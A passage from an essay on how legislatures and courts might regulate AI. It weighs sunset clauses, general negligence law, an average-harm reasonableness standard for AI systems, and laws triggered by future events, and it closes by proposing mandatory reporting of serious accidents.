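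It is also unclear whether sunsets make laws easier to pass. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read about a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of people with public insurance. Some versions had no expiry date, some had a fixed one, and some would expire unless an evaluation showed that the law worked. Expiry dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The study tested members of the public, not legislators, so its result is only a reason not to assume that a sunset will win over opponents.

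A good result in the evaluation that Underhill and Ayres describe could either renew the law automatically or only allow legislators to renew it, in which case it would still lapse if they did nothing. Requiring a vote suits immunity for developers, who can easily ask for one. Automatic renewal is better for a law that protects people or AI systems with little political influence, because they could otherwise lose that protection through legislators' inattention.

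*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) examines laws passed after the 2001 attacks as responses to newly recognised risks, and argues that temporary laws should be the normal choice in some fields. AI is a good candidate. A ban on AI personhood could expire with little harm, since the question would return to ordinary law. A temporary grant of property rights would need rules for closing accounts and paying debts when it expired. Legislatures cannot put an expiry date on a constitutional ruling.

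### Legislating early or waiting

Gregory Dickinson, the law professor who wrote with Frazier, wants legislators to do less. In *Law Proofing the Future*, he argues that the general law of negligence, fraud, contract and property can deal with most new technology. Legislators who act early have to guess how people will use an invention. The largest companies help write the rules, and small competitors struggle to comply. Courts, by contrast, see a real injury and hear from both sides.

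His main example is the computer-access statute that Amazon used against Perplexity. In 1986 Congress was thinking of hackers who broke into government and financial systems. Ten years later it extended the statute to practically any computer connected to the internet. Ordinary employees then risked breaking a federal criminal law by using an office computer against company policy. The Supreme Court did not interpret the statute until 2021, when it held that people who are entitled to obtain information do not violate the statute merely by using it for a forbidden purpose.

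This is good evidence against broad criminal laws about new technology, but also against relying on courts. The appeals courts disagreed about the statute for decades, and the Supreme Court took 35 years to resolve a question that a precise amendment would have settled faster.

Dickinson's argument is more convincing on accidents. If nobody can say why a self-driving car swerved, a court could presume carelessness and make the company disprove it, or hold the company liable without proof of fault. He also describes Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to call an AI system reasonable if it causes less harm than the average of all humans and AI systems doing the same task.

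Suppose humans make 80% of delivery trips and have ten accidents per million, while AI systems make the other 20% and have five. The average is nine, so a system with eight accidents per million is reasonable. If AI systems later make 80% of the trips and accident rates stay the same, the average falls to six and the system with eight is no longer reasonable, even though no one has amended a statute.

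Martin Skladany, also a law professor, wants to achieve a similar result through legislation. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, he proposes that legislatures pass laws now that take effect only if specified events occur. For instance, heavy job losses might trigger larger unemployment benefits, and more capable models might trigger tighter limits on who can use them. He argues that problems become harder to control as they grow, and that companies would benefit from knowing the rules in advance. In response to the worry that legislators will make mistakes, he points out that they can always amend the triggers.

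History suggests they often won't. A trigger also requires predicting what to measure, and the computing thresholds show how quickly a reasonable measure can go out of date. Triggers based on effects, such as injuries or job losses, should last longer than those based on how engineers build a model. But they can respond only after harm has begun, which is a serious weakness if one failure could kill thousands of people.

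Waiting for the courts also risks lock-in. An injured person may bring an ordinary negligence claim, but the company can raise a First Amendment defence, as OpenAI does in the Florida State University suit that Law360 has followed. If that defence reached the Supreme Court, a case about one company's alleged negligence could produce a constitutional rule about all AI output. Early legislation can have the same result, since companies also challenge statutes, as xAI has done. Legislators can lower the risk by writing duties that do not depend on what a chatbot says, such as checking users' ages or reporting serious accidents.

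Both approaches are slow compared with the technology. Megan Garcia's suit lasted about 15 months before it settled, while developers release new models every few months. A finding that one model had a defective design may be of little use in judging its successor. A general duty to take reasonable care would still apply, which favours Dickinson's standards over detailed rules about particular models.

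General law is less suitable where money cannot repair the damage or where the victim has no right to sue. Dickinson and Frazier accept narrow, temporary statutes for genuine gaps, so they are closer to Skladany than their rhetoric suggests. A sensible early statute would require serious accidents to be reported. It would give courts and legislators evidence they now lack, and repealing it would only remove a duty to report.
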